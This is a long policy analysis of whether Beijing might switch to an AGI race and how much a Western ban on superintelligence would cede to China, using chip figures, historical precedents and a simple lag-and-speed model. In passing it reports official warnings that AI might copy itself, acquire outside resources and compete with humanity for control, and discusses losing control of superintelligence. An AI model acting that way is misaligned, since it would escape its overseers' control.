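### Deployment as a source of money and chips

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that sales to factories can help pay for the next general model, even if using the current one there does nothing to improve it. According to The Low Down, Liang told investors that DeepSeek might later have to rely on revenue from business customers. American developers also fund research with product revenue, so this funding doesn't depend on any Chinese theory of intelligence.

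In China, though, the money buys less research than it would in America, because chips are scarcer than money. In the short run, a successful AI Plus could even slow frontier work if more developers had to use most of their computing power to serve customers, as Alibaba was doing in early 2026.

Over a longer period the effect could reverse. Firms that rent AI built on Huawei's chips give Huawei revenue to expand production and a reason to fix the software that makes its chips awkward to use. The factories and data centres that serve AI Plus could later supply a large training run. Deployment would then have helped China toward AGI by building up its chip industry, regardless of what the robots had learned.

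### What an observer could miss

Anyone who looks only for giant training runs could overlook a programme of this kind, because much of its learning would happen in small steps at robot training centres and in factories, and officials would describe it as industrial policy. It would probably still be detectable. The loop Zhang Peng describes starts with a capable general model, and Andrew Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for embodied AI. Someone would still have to train such a model, which takes a lot of chips.

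A developer's choice of words doesn't reliably show whether it is pursuing AGI, either. Qian points out that the Shanghai Innovation Institute described its self-improving system in terms of agents and the state's AI Plus targets, without mentioning recursive self-improvement. MiniMax also left out the term in February 2026 when it said that AI was generating 80% of its new code. Neither was necessarily hiding anything, since automating software work is useful even to people who have no interest in AGI.

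In 2022 Hannas and colleagues proposed a "watchboard", a database of people, institutions and research that analysts would keep up to date and use to anticipate developments in Chinese AI. It would help analysts follow publicly funded institutes, which publish papers and announce their plans, but it might not have helped much with DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

By late 2025 about ten provinces and cities had put robots or embodied AI into their annual work reports, but counting every such project as AGI research would overstate how much of it China is doing. A project using deployment to reach AGI would collect data from many unrelated workplaces to train one general model. The model would improve at tasks the data didn't cover, and its robots would need fewer demonstrations in each new factory. If Zidong Taichu's scores on general benchmarks rose faster than Wuhan's chips could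 explain, and analysts could rule out distillation, the city's feedback loop would deserve a much closer look.

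## What could make Beijing switch to a race, and what would show it?

Beijing put applications first in 2025 and 2026, but it could change its priorities faster than it could build a chip factory. Some events would give China's leaders a stronger reason to want AGI, while others would only make AGI easier to reach.

### What might change Beijing's mind

**An American breakthrough** might push Beijing into a race. Anthropic's Mythos, which finds security flaws by itself, gave a small preview in 2026. Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint (2026), which carried a Wall Street Journal report. Zhipu said in August that it had, though the claim is its own. This was fast following under pressure, since Beijing asked for one dangerous ability that an American company had already shown to be possible. An American system that visibly did most of its developer's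 research might provoke a much larger response, because Chinese companies could fall further behind every month they spent copying it.

A military or cyber shock could push Beijing into a race if it convinced the leadership that narrower systems couldn't protect the country. If somebody used American AI to cripple a Chinese power grid, for example, security officials such as Chen Yixin would gain influence over AI policy. They would probably start by hardening networks, shutting out foreign models and buying more military AI, none of which requires AGI.

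**A Chinese breakthrough** might make Beijing switch to a race. The closest precedent is DeepSeek's R1. The State Council issued AI Plus seven months after R1's release, so Beijing responded mostly by spreading the technology. But R1 only matched what American companies could already do. If DeepSeek solved continual learning before American companies did, officials would have a lead to protect and might respond very differently.

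**More chips** could make Beijing switch to a race, but it looks unlikely to get them from abroad soon. Days before the November summit, Washington tightened its controls, and Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese factories plan to make more. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, puts their current output at under 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, and presumably counts only advanced ones. The goal is 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. If the factories came anywhere near those targets, Beijing could choose from about 2028 between using the chips to serve customers and using them to train much larger models.

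**An American halt** could push Beijing to race. Taking the lead, which had looked out of reach, might then seem to require only money and chips, and Chinese founders would ask the government for both. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that China would carry on at the same speed. It argues that Chinese developers save effort by following the leader, as cyclists do by riding close behind one, and would lose that advantage if the leader stopped.

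An American halt could also convince Chinese leaders that the danger was real, because giving up a lead would be a far more credible warning than an essay by an American executive. Or they might suspect a trick and speed up while they could. Their response would probably depend on what else America was doing to China at the time.

### How quickly has Beijing mobilised before?

| Programme | Trigger | Mobilisation | Delay | Result |
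|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Taiwan Strait crisis from September 1954, after American nuclear threats in the Korean War | Mao decides to build a bomb, January 1955 | 4 months | First test, October 1964 |
| Satellite | Soviet launch of Sputnik, October 1957 | Mao calls for a Chinese satellite, May 1958; lasting effort from 1965 | 7 months, then over 7 years | First launch, April 1970 |
| National AI plan | AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol, March 2016 | State Council plan, July 2017 | 16 months | A boom in AI investment, but no lead at the frontier |
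| Chips | No single event before 2014; American controls in October 2022 | First "Big Fund", 2014; third phase, May 2024 | Unclear, then 19 months | 41% of China's AI chip market by 2026 |

China's atomic bomb program is the best evidence that the Party can concentrate on one technology at the expense of almost everything else. Its scientists kept working through the famine of 1959 to 1961 and after the Soviet Union withdrew its help. But China was the fifth country to test a bomb, and Mao didn't need to be first to deter an attack. He also knew that a bomb would work, and China could mine its own uranium. The program is therefore a better precedent for a determined effort to catch up than for a race to build something nobody has built, with chips that China can't yet make in sufficient numbers.

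China's satellite programme is a reason not to take an early announcement too seriously. Within months of Sputnik, Mao wanted a satellite, but officials cut the project back in early 1959 because China lacked the money and technology, and serious work began six years later. An instruction to "explore" paths to AGI could likewise come years before any serious effort.

The closest precedent in subject matter is the victory of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It impressed many people in China, where Go originated, and the national AI plan followed 16 months later. It is hard to say how much the match contributed, since the Obama White House had also published AI strategy reports in October 2016 and Chinese investors were already excited about AI. The most applicable part of the precedent is the form of Beijing's response to a foreign breakthrough in general learning methods, which was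 an industrial plan with targets for the size of the market.

The state's drive for chips bears most directly on what a race would require. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* dates the first semiconductor funds to 2014, well before the main American controls. By May 2026 Chinese companies had 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. That is real progress, though American restrictions helped by keeping out Nvidia's best products. After twelve years of funding and political attention, China still doesn't make enough advanced chips, and an AGI programme would face the same shortage.

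Beijing has usually taken between a few months and a year and a half to respond to a shock with a decision, a plan or a fund. The cases behind this estimate are a biased sample because they leave out the shocks that Beijing ignored. Results took much longer, about ten years for the atomic bomb and more than twelve for the first satellite. Results in AI might come faster because China already has good laboratories that are months behind the frontier. The quickest change a new policy could make is to reallocate existing chips.

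### How China answered the calls to slow down

In September 2026, China's leaders had a chance to react to American talk of slowing down AI development. On the 12th, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay proposing a temporary pause in work on the most advanced systems so that companies could test them thoroughly. The heads of OpenAI and xAI broadly agreed.

State media were suspicious. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, said the proposal seemed reasonable at first sight but had a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI, according to Vesti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site that drew on Newsweek. *China Daily* asked whether the makers of a potential "monster" had discovered a new danger to humanity or were expressing an old worry about competitors. Mint reported that a foreign ministry spokesman called the American appeals "fearmongering".

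Amodei was open about this agenda, asking in the same essay for a ban on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and for tighter controls on distillation. He wanted democracies to set the pace of any slowdown so that America kept its lead. A Chinese official could agree with everything he said about the dangers of AI and still reject those terms. The reaction is therefore good evidence of how Beijing responds to a proposed slowdown that comes with new restrictions on China, but weak evidence of how it would respond to one without them.

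Newspapers may also be a poor guide to what China's leaders think. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote on X that Chinese state media seemed to be reacting to a strong belief that American laboratories want to keep China in second place. He thinks the articles don't necessarily reflect what Chinese leaders fear. According to Puel's article, the leaders and the heads of Chinese technology companies had said little about runaway AI development compared with Americans and Europeans.

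Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal's reporters that an existential threat from AI looked distant because the technology was immature and they still trailed the Americans by months or more. One explanation Zilan Qian offered the reporters is that American researchers work closer to the frontier and may see more dangerous behaviour. Another is that Chinese laboratories don't have the same habit of studying how their work affects society. If she is right, Chinese engineers may worry more as their models improve, but a laboratory that rarely looks for dangerous behaviour could miss it.

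Nobody reported a Chinese company slowing down. In July, Tang Jie had told Zhipu's staff that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, which he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI reaches its decisions. That is a large promise for a company that raised $5 billion in September, so its actual spending on safety will be worth watching.

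Beijing has issued warnings and rules about losing control of AI. In May, three agencies published a policy on AI agents to prevent "operational loss of control". The cyberspace regulator had already warned in its 2025 safety framework that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with humanity for control. Two days after Amodei's essay, China's cybersecurity standards body published an update calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials evidently take some of the same dangers seriously, but they want to supervise AI while development continues.

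Trump and Xi agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" after their Shenzhen meeting but gave no details, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two men had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

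### The scenario in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of China switching to a race is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, Xi decides in mid-2026 that China must catch up. The state nationalises AI research, and the best researchers join one fictional company, DeepCent. It also builds a guarded development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station on China's east coast. DeepCent and its partners soon control almost half of China's AI computing power, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

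The scenario was right about some of the background. Its Chinese developers trail by about six months in mid-2026 and are short of chips, much like the real ones. It also has Chinese spies steal an American model early in 2027, whereas the theft that American companies complained about in 2026 was mostly distillation. But the central decision had not visibly happened by late 2026. How close China had come to it differs from one sign to the next:

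- **Merged laboratories: no.** DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba still compete. State-owned firms hold shares in DeepSeek, but Liang Wenfeng has kept control. In September the internet regulator was even investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' requests to Claude, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua.
- **Chips reassigned from commercial use: no sign of it.** By Liang's account, Huawei was still favouring the internet giants over DeepSeek in May. Earlier in the year Beijing let DeepSeek buy Nvidia's H200, but that added to its supply without taking chips from anyone's customers.
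- **Very large single training clusters: planned.** The industry ministry wants clusters of up to 100,000 chips for the most ambitious projects, according to Exame. The "AGI" projects it backed a few years earlier were about a hundredth of that size.
- **Researchers barred from travelling or publishing: partly.** Leading researchers need permission to go abroad. Chinese laboratories still publish papers, including the ByteDance roadmap to self-improving AI in September.
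- **An end to open-weight releases: no.** Moonshot and Zhipu were still releasing models in the summer of 2026, and Liang expected DeepSeek to keep doing so too.
- **A named central programme: none in public.** "Touch High" belongs to Zhipu. In February Xi told researchers and entrepreneurs to make full use of China's ability to pool resources for major undertakings, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which relayed a New York Times report. That is how the Party likes to describe the bomb and the satellite. But the same report says that the leadership puts immediate applications ahead of AGI.

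The cluster plan deserves the closest attention because a frontier developer would need such a cluster. With 100,000 Huawei chips, it would have half of what Liang thinks is needed for a model as large as America's biggest. The ministry's overall target suggests less urgency. The ministry wants AI computing capacity to rise from 2,180 exaflops in June 2026 to 9,800 by 2030, or about 40% a year, after growth of 177% in the year before. Chinese officials often set targets they are sure to beat, but a government in a hurry would be unlikely to plan for growth to slow that much.

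Beijing is also preparing to share much of this capacity. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that officials and engineers at the World AI Conference in July presented a national grid that would make computing power as easy to use as electricity. Such a grid could later direct computing power to one favoured user, but as designed it is almost the opposite of DeepCent's zone. Building it should also take decades.

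Beijing has tightened the travel curbs in steps. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as for their rank. Rules that took effect on 15 September let the state stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg, relayed by Internetua, reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies also needed permission.

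Fear of losing its best engineers to foreigners would explain Beijing's use of these controls more simply than a secret weapons programme, even though China has long placed the same controls on nuclear scientists. That fear also fits the timing, since Meta had agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and Beijing forced Meta to undo the deal. It would be reason enough for every one of these rules, but it would not explain a further rule that stopped researchers from publishing.

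### What could stay hidden, and for how long

Observers can see a programme and still misread it, as the Americans did with China's first atomic bomb. American satellites photographed the test site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced about two weeks beforehand that a test might be coming. But American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, and it used uranium.

An AI programme would leave a different trail. The periods below are rough guesses.

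| Sign | How long it could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Merged laboratories | Weeks, because staff talk and listed companies owe their shareholders news; quiet sharing of methods could last a year or more |
| Reassigned chips | A few months if customers lost service; a year or more if only new chips went to research |
| A giant cluster | Less than the year or more it takes to build, since satellites can see it; its purpose could stay secret for longer |
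| Travel bans | Months: the 2026 curbs began early in the year and reached the press in May |
| Withheld models | Six months to a year, if a company went on publishing weaker ones |
| A central programme | Years, if it had no public name or budget |

A gradual switch would be the hardest to detect. Officials could tell a few companies to share their methods, steer each new batch of chips toward research and describe the data centres as part of the national grid. Each step would look like ordinary industrial policy, and the programme might be a year old by the time unusually fast progress revealed it.

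A false alarm is also possible, and may be more likely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, usually by reading a central policy document as a description of what China can already do. They could easily make this mistake about the planned clusters. Analysts should wait to count the chips until they are running, and then find out who uses them.

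### Would a late convert take greater risks?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that he was relieved China's government did not seem "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will transform everything. He worried about what would happen if it became convinced late. In the passage Qian quotes, he says that latecomers face worse consequences and that "dangerous outcomes are very possible".

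If Beijing decided in 2028 that America was a year from a decisive advantage, it would have no time to build up chip factories or train a new generation of researchers. Its remaining options would be bad ones, such as dropping safety tests, stealing an American model, sabotaging data centres or threatening Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner described a similar turning point in *the free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that once the Party "wakes up to AGI" it has a clear path to competing, at least until American laboratories become much better at protecting their secrets.

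Nobody seems to have answered Ball directly, but one possible reply is that if Beijing joined the race late and was still short of chips, it couldn't run a reckless training programme on the American scale, however much risk it accepted. This addresses the fear of a careless Chinese laboratory better than the fear of theft or sabotage, because those need few chips.

People who come to believe in AGI may also come to fear it, as *Qiushi*'s warning of November 2026 suggests. If Beijing becomes frightened, it is at least as likely to want an agreement as a race, provided it thinks America would keep the agreement. The companies may be less cautious. jacquesthibs has the impression that they now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and people who expect only a very capable assistant have less reason to fear losing control of it.

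Ball's worry is strongest if Beijing changes its mind suddenly, during a crisis, with no working channel between the two governments. An early, gradual change would leave time to negotiate, but it would also give China more years to build computing clusters. American policy affects which happens. If Washington treats every Chinese plan as proof of a race and speeds up in response, it raises the chance of a sudden American breakthrough that could frighten Beijing.

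## How much would a Western ban on superintelligence give up to China?

If America and its allies banned superintelligence and China didn't, the West could lose four things: its lead in frontier AI, economic gains from using AI, military advantage, and influence over the standards that other countries adopt. People who warn of "losing to China" often treat these as one loss. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* would leave existing systems legal, so the ban it proposes would affect some of the four much more than others.

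The ban would directly limit only frontier capability. Western companies could keep improving their models until they came close to superintelligence, but would then have to wait while Chinese companies caught up and perhaps overtook them.

Economic gains depend more on how much AI a country can run and how well its firms use it than on having the best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few lines can still build a flagship product, but it builds fewer of them and each costs more. A Chinese developer could therefore match the best American model and still serve far fewer customers. Parrack estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China put half of its computing power into research and America matched that amount,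 America would have roughly 17 times as much left for running AI (8.5 units against 0.5, where one unit is China's total).

A ban would still have economic costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and some of those cures may need systems that the ban prohibits. Investors might also fund fewer data centres if companies could no longer promise them superintelligence, which would shrink the nine-to-one advantage. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue even under milder limits, though it doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

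Most military uses of AI would stay legal. Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* describes gains in areas ranging from logistics to autonomous weapons, none of which requires a machine that outperforms humans at essentially everything. The ban also wouldn't cover a system that was superhuman at only one task, such as finding submarines. The West would lose a military advantage only if superintelligence could do something that large numbers of lesser systems couldn't.

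The effect on standards is harder to judge. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that the countries leading in AI development and deployment can shape the rules that govern it. Under a ban, the West might lead in deployment but not in development. Foreign governments and firms could still buy American products. Beall (2025) told a US House committee that America should spread its AI technology abroad before its allies had to choose Beijing's, but also that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He evidently thought America could compete hard for customers without trying to win that race. American influence would be more likely to suffer later, if Chinese products became clearly better than anything Western companies could legally sell.

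### A simple model of the lead

A little arithmetic shows what the frontier loss depends on. The model below is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the leader stops completely, and that the follower is *L* months behind and then advances at a fraction *a* of the leader's former speed. The follower draws level after *L*/*a* months. After *T* months it is ahead by

*aT* − *L*

months, or behind if the result is negative. A "month" here means the progress the leader used to make in a month. The table shows three cases for a ban that has lasted two years (*T* = 24).

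| Lag (*L*) | Follower's speed (*a*) | Draws level after | Position after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 4 months | 20 months ahead |
| 4 months | 0.5 | 8 months | 8 months ahead |
| 7 months | 0.25 | 28 months | 1 month behind |

If China started four months behind and advanced at half America's pre-ban speed, after two years it would have twice America's original lead. At America's full pre-ban speed, it would have five times that lead. If it started seven months behind and advanced at a quarter of America's pre-ban speed, it would still be behind after two years.

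Raising the lag, *L*, from 4 to 7 months changes the result by only three months, while raising *a* from 0.25 to 1 changes it by 18 months. Evaluators have worked hard to measure the lag, but nobody has measured *a*, and nobody can while Chinese companies still have American ones to follow.

The dispute over China's aims is largely about *a*. Someone who thinks Beijing mainly wants applications expects scarce chips to keep going to customers after an American halt, slowing frontier research. Someone who thinks China is racing expects Beijing to see an opportunity and move those chips to research. The two could therefore disagree about how much a ban would give up to China even if they agreed on every benchmark score.

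The model leaves out at least three things that matter:

- **The ban line is above today's frontier.** The clock starts only when Western companies actually have to stop, and until then the ban costs them no lead. However, nobody knows exactly where the line is, so a cautious regulator might stop them well before they reached it.
- **Recursive self-improvement could raise *a* over time.** Suppose the follower starts at 0.25, but its speed doubles every six months because its AI does more and more of the research. In two years it covers 22.5 months of progress instead of 6. With a lag of seven months, it ends up 15.5 months ahead instead of one month behind.
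- **Chinese policy could change.** If *a* were 0.25 for a year and Beijing's intervention then raised it to 0.75, China would finish five months ahead from the same starting point.

### What determines the follower's speed

Chips probably matter most. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could grow each year and still shrink relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's is growing faster. If Chinese companies had to rely on Huawei, they probably couldn't increase their computing power as quickly as American companies have, so *a* would be below 1.

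Chinese companies get some of this back through efficiency, which is much more central to research in their labs than in American ones, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. One method is quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so the model needs less memory and computing. ChinaTalk doubts that this gives China an overall edge, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and also adopt the efficient methods that Chinese researchers publish.

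The other big influence on *a* is having a leader to follow. ChinaTalk estimates this effect using figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese models are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers had no leader to follow.

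These figures suggest a different version of the model. When America stops, Chinese companies keep the models they have already built, but with only their own resources they would have been 14 months behind the American frontier. They would therefore need about 14 months to pass it on their own. After 24 months they would be about ten months ahead, the same result as *L* = 7 and *a* = 0.7 in the simple model. This assumes that their computing power keeps growing at its past rate, which new American restrictions make less likely.

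Parrack's figures imply a lower speed. He thinks that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster when their models are equally capable. That would make *a* about 1/1.9, or 0.53. The speedup is roughly the square root of the computing ratio, and if the same rule applied to IFP's ratio of 16, *a* would be only 0.25. These estimates are too rough to settle the matter, but they put *a* between a quarter and three-quarters. If China carried on at full speed, as is usually feared, *a* would be 1.

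After a ban, the best legal American models would still be on sale, so Chinese companies could keep copying them until they caught up. Copying works especially well for coding. According to ChinaTalk, customers can see a coding agent's actions even when its developer hides the reasoning, and a Chinese company can check the code by running it. Since AI research is mostly software work, Chinese companies could reach the American frontier with good tools for going beyond it.

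A ban might also help China recruit AI researchers. Qian notes that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of America's top AI researchers in 2025. She thinks few would leave during a slowdown, partly because American laboratories let them see frontier research. A ban would weaken that appeal for anyone who wanted to build superintelligence, though higher pay and more chips would still be reasons to stay.

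### The cost under three readings of China

If China puts **diffusion** first, most of its chips would continue to serve factories, offices and consumers. Companies such as DeepSeek would continue frontier research with little more help than they get now. A lag of seven months and an *a* of 0.25 would be a reasonable guess, and the West would then lose almost its whole lead during a two-year ban, but China wouldn't pull ahead. The countries would compete mainly over who used AI best. The ban wouldn't stop America from competing in the use of AI, but it wouldn't help America match China's existing strengths either. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says China leads in physical AI, such as robots.

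A **fast follower** might keep up its present speed while it could still copy American models, and reach the frontier in seven months. It would then have to advance without models to copy. At an *a* of 0.25 for the remaining 17 months, it would finish about four months ahead, and at 0.5, eight or nine months ahead. The result depends on whether Chinese companies would pay for risky research that they have so far mostly left to Americans.

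If China is **racing**, it would probably pool its laboratories' computing power. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than America did. In its scenario, a single Chinese project has 10% of the world's computing power and the leading American project has 15 to 20%. By the square-root rule, the Chinese project would move at 70 to 80% of the American speed. With a lag of seven months and an *a* of 0.75, China would finish a two-year ban 11 months ahead. That estimate may be too high, because Parrack's nine-to-one ratio implies that China has less computing power to concentrate than the scenario assumed.

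All of these results assume that the West does nothing for two years. In practice it could lift the ban if China came close to superintelligence, and it would still have far more computing power. If China were five months ahead and moving at half the old American speed, American companies restarting at full speed would catch up in ten months. The West could recover from that delay unless China used its lead to do something irreversible. The West would also have to notice in time that China was ahead, and a Chinese company could keep its best model secret for months.

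### Is America's lead a limit on slowing down?

Amodei's essay contains the best-known version of the claim that China limits how much America can slow AI development. He proposes pacing rather than a ban, so training and technical progress would continue, but companies would have time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would have time to check. In a passage that Qian quotes, he says that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian countries. If they slow down by more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

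In the model's terms, Amodei says that America can stop for *L* months without falling behind. That is correct only if *a* is 1. Otherwise America can stop for *L*/*a* months, which is 14 months if the lag is seven months and China moves at half speed. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the danger, provided developers used the time well. With a seven-month lag, America could stop for a year without falling behind if *a* were no higher than 0.58, and for two years if *a* were no higher than 0.29. So the extra time he wants may fit within the limit he describes, but only if China depends heavily on American progress.

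Slowing down would give up less of America's lead than stopping. If America continued at half speed and China at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. If China also dropped to half speed because it had less to copy, it would never catch up. ChinaTalk expects something in between. It concludes that limits on what companies may use for research, such as caps on computing power, would take away a chunk of America's lead but probably not all of it. It is more optimistic about rules that only delay the release of new models, because Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to start learning from those models.

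A lead also helps only if China can't steal it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can copy models or research secrets overnight, and he doesn't think the laboratories are on course to stop a determined state. Theft could cut *L* to almost nothing, with or without a ban. Parrack proposes using the time gained by slowing down to improve security. This seems sensible, but it also means a ban without better security would be much riskier than the lag figures suggest.

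Qian objects that people who cite America's lead never say how large it has to be. In Washington, several people told her that America needed tighter export controls and better protection against distillation to be comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She notes that Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

She also says that although evaluations have shown Chinese models months behind for the past year, people who worry about China then point to its electricity, engineers, data or factories. She calls this the "but China" bundle. In her account, the worry is partly psychological, and "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. One way to get further ahead is to let AI improve itself faster, which is one of the dangers Amodei wants to slow down.

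Amodei is still right that a country that stops for long enough will lose its lead to one that doesn't. But her objection shows that the length of the halt and China's speed matter too. Anyone who says that America can't risk stopping should be able to say how long a halt they mean and how fast they expect China to move, so that others can check the claim against evidence. If America halted for a year and China continued at half speed, America would need a six-month lead to avoid falling behind, and it probably has that already. Someone who thinks that lead is too small must expect China to move faster or the halt to last longer, or want a larger margin for error.

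### Would the first superintelligence be decisive?

A lead of a few months would be worth almost any sacrifice if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent apparently believes this. Sheehan told Thompson that, in Bessent's view, a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and hold it in permanent subservience. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) sets out a similar theory, in which America loses its economic and military dominance if China gains a decisive advantage. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026).

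For superintelligence to let one country dominate a nuclear-armed rival, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a rival that can still retaliate is very hard to dominate. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a hypothetical "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. Others suggest that AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that stops every missile.

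Sheehan doubts all this and says that people who work on nuclear security have a very hard time accepting it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The paper doesn't treat his argument as conclusive, and compares people guessing at what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

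Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether a lead is decisive depends on its size. If AI progress were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might have a decisive advantage over one at level 15 but not over one at level 29. Military strength may also depend on manufacturing large numbers of weapons such as drones. America's present lead of several months has not allowed it to dominate China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't just stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

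The best reply is that a lead of months could matter much more once recursive self-improvement begins. If AI made ten years of progress in one, an eight-month lead would be like a lead of almost seven years today. The danger of a one-sided ban therefore depends heavily on how sudden that acceleration would be. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the related assumption that everything will be decided within about two years, and notes that Amodei was already warning of such a window in January 2025. If there is no short window, a country that falls behind can catch up.

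Even a decisive technology gives an advantage only to someone who controls it. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a common view there that racing is "competing to be the one with the privilege of killing everyone". If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, neither China nor America would gain anything by building one first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the sudden acceleration most likely to produce a decisive lead would also make it harder for any human to stay in control.

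A one-sided ban wouldn't protect the West from a Chinese superintelligence, but it would delay the first superintelligence. If the ban stopped Western companies just before they built one, and China were *L* months behind, the first would arrive *L*/*a* months later than without the ban, where *a* is China's speed as a fraction of America's. With a seven-month gap, the delay would be seven months if China matched the American speed and 28 months if it moved at a quarter of that speed. People who mainly fear China see these months as the time before America loses its lead, while people who mainly fear losing control of AI see them as extra time for safety research.

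### The arguments over racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it gets a decisive advantage.
3. A country's security depends on who that is.
4. A rival is racing or probably will.

Supporters add that AGI's benefits would come sooner, and that researchers learn how to control advanced AI by working with it. The second argument is weaker against a ban that leaves today's systems legal, because researchers could keep studying them. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Racing also leaves less time for that study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

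Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of AI was a reason to race. He wanted America to build a healthy lead, then "cash in" part of it on safety when the dangerous stage arrived. Amodei takes a similar position but thinks America should start doing so now. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China wouldn't attack first, that America could intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They also worry that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

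Racing to build superintelligence could provoke an attack. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this part of the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence would be decisive, China would have good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. Under a one-sided ban, America might likewise consider attacking Chinese data centres if it thought China was about to reach superintelligence, so a ban could reduce the risk of a Chinese attack but leave the risk of an American one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over a technology that still looks theoretical, but they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

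Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the table of payoffs in which racing was always the better choice. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. In the revised table, racing and holding back both give 3 if the rival holds back. But if the rival races, as in the case of a one-sided ban, racing still gives 1 and holding back gives 0.

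They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. In the simple model, a Western ban might therefore lower *a* by easing Chinese fears as well as by removing the leader. But it might raise *a* if Beijing saw a chance to take the lead.

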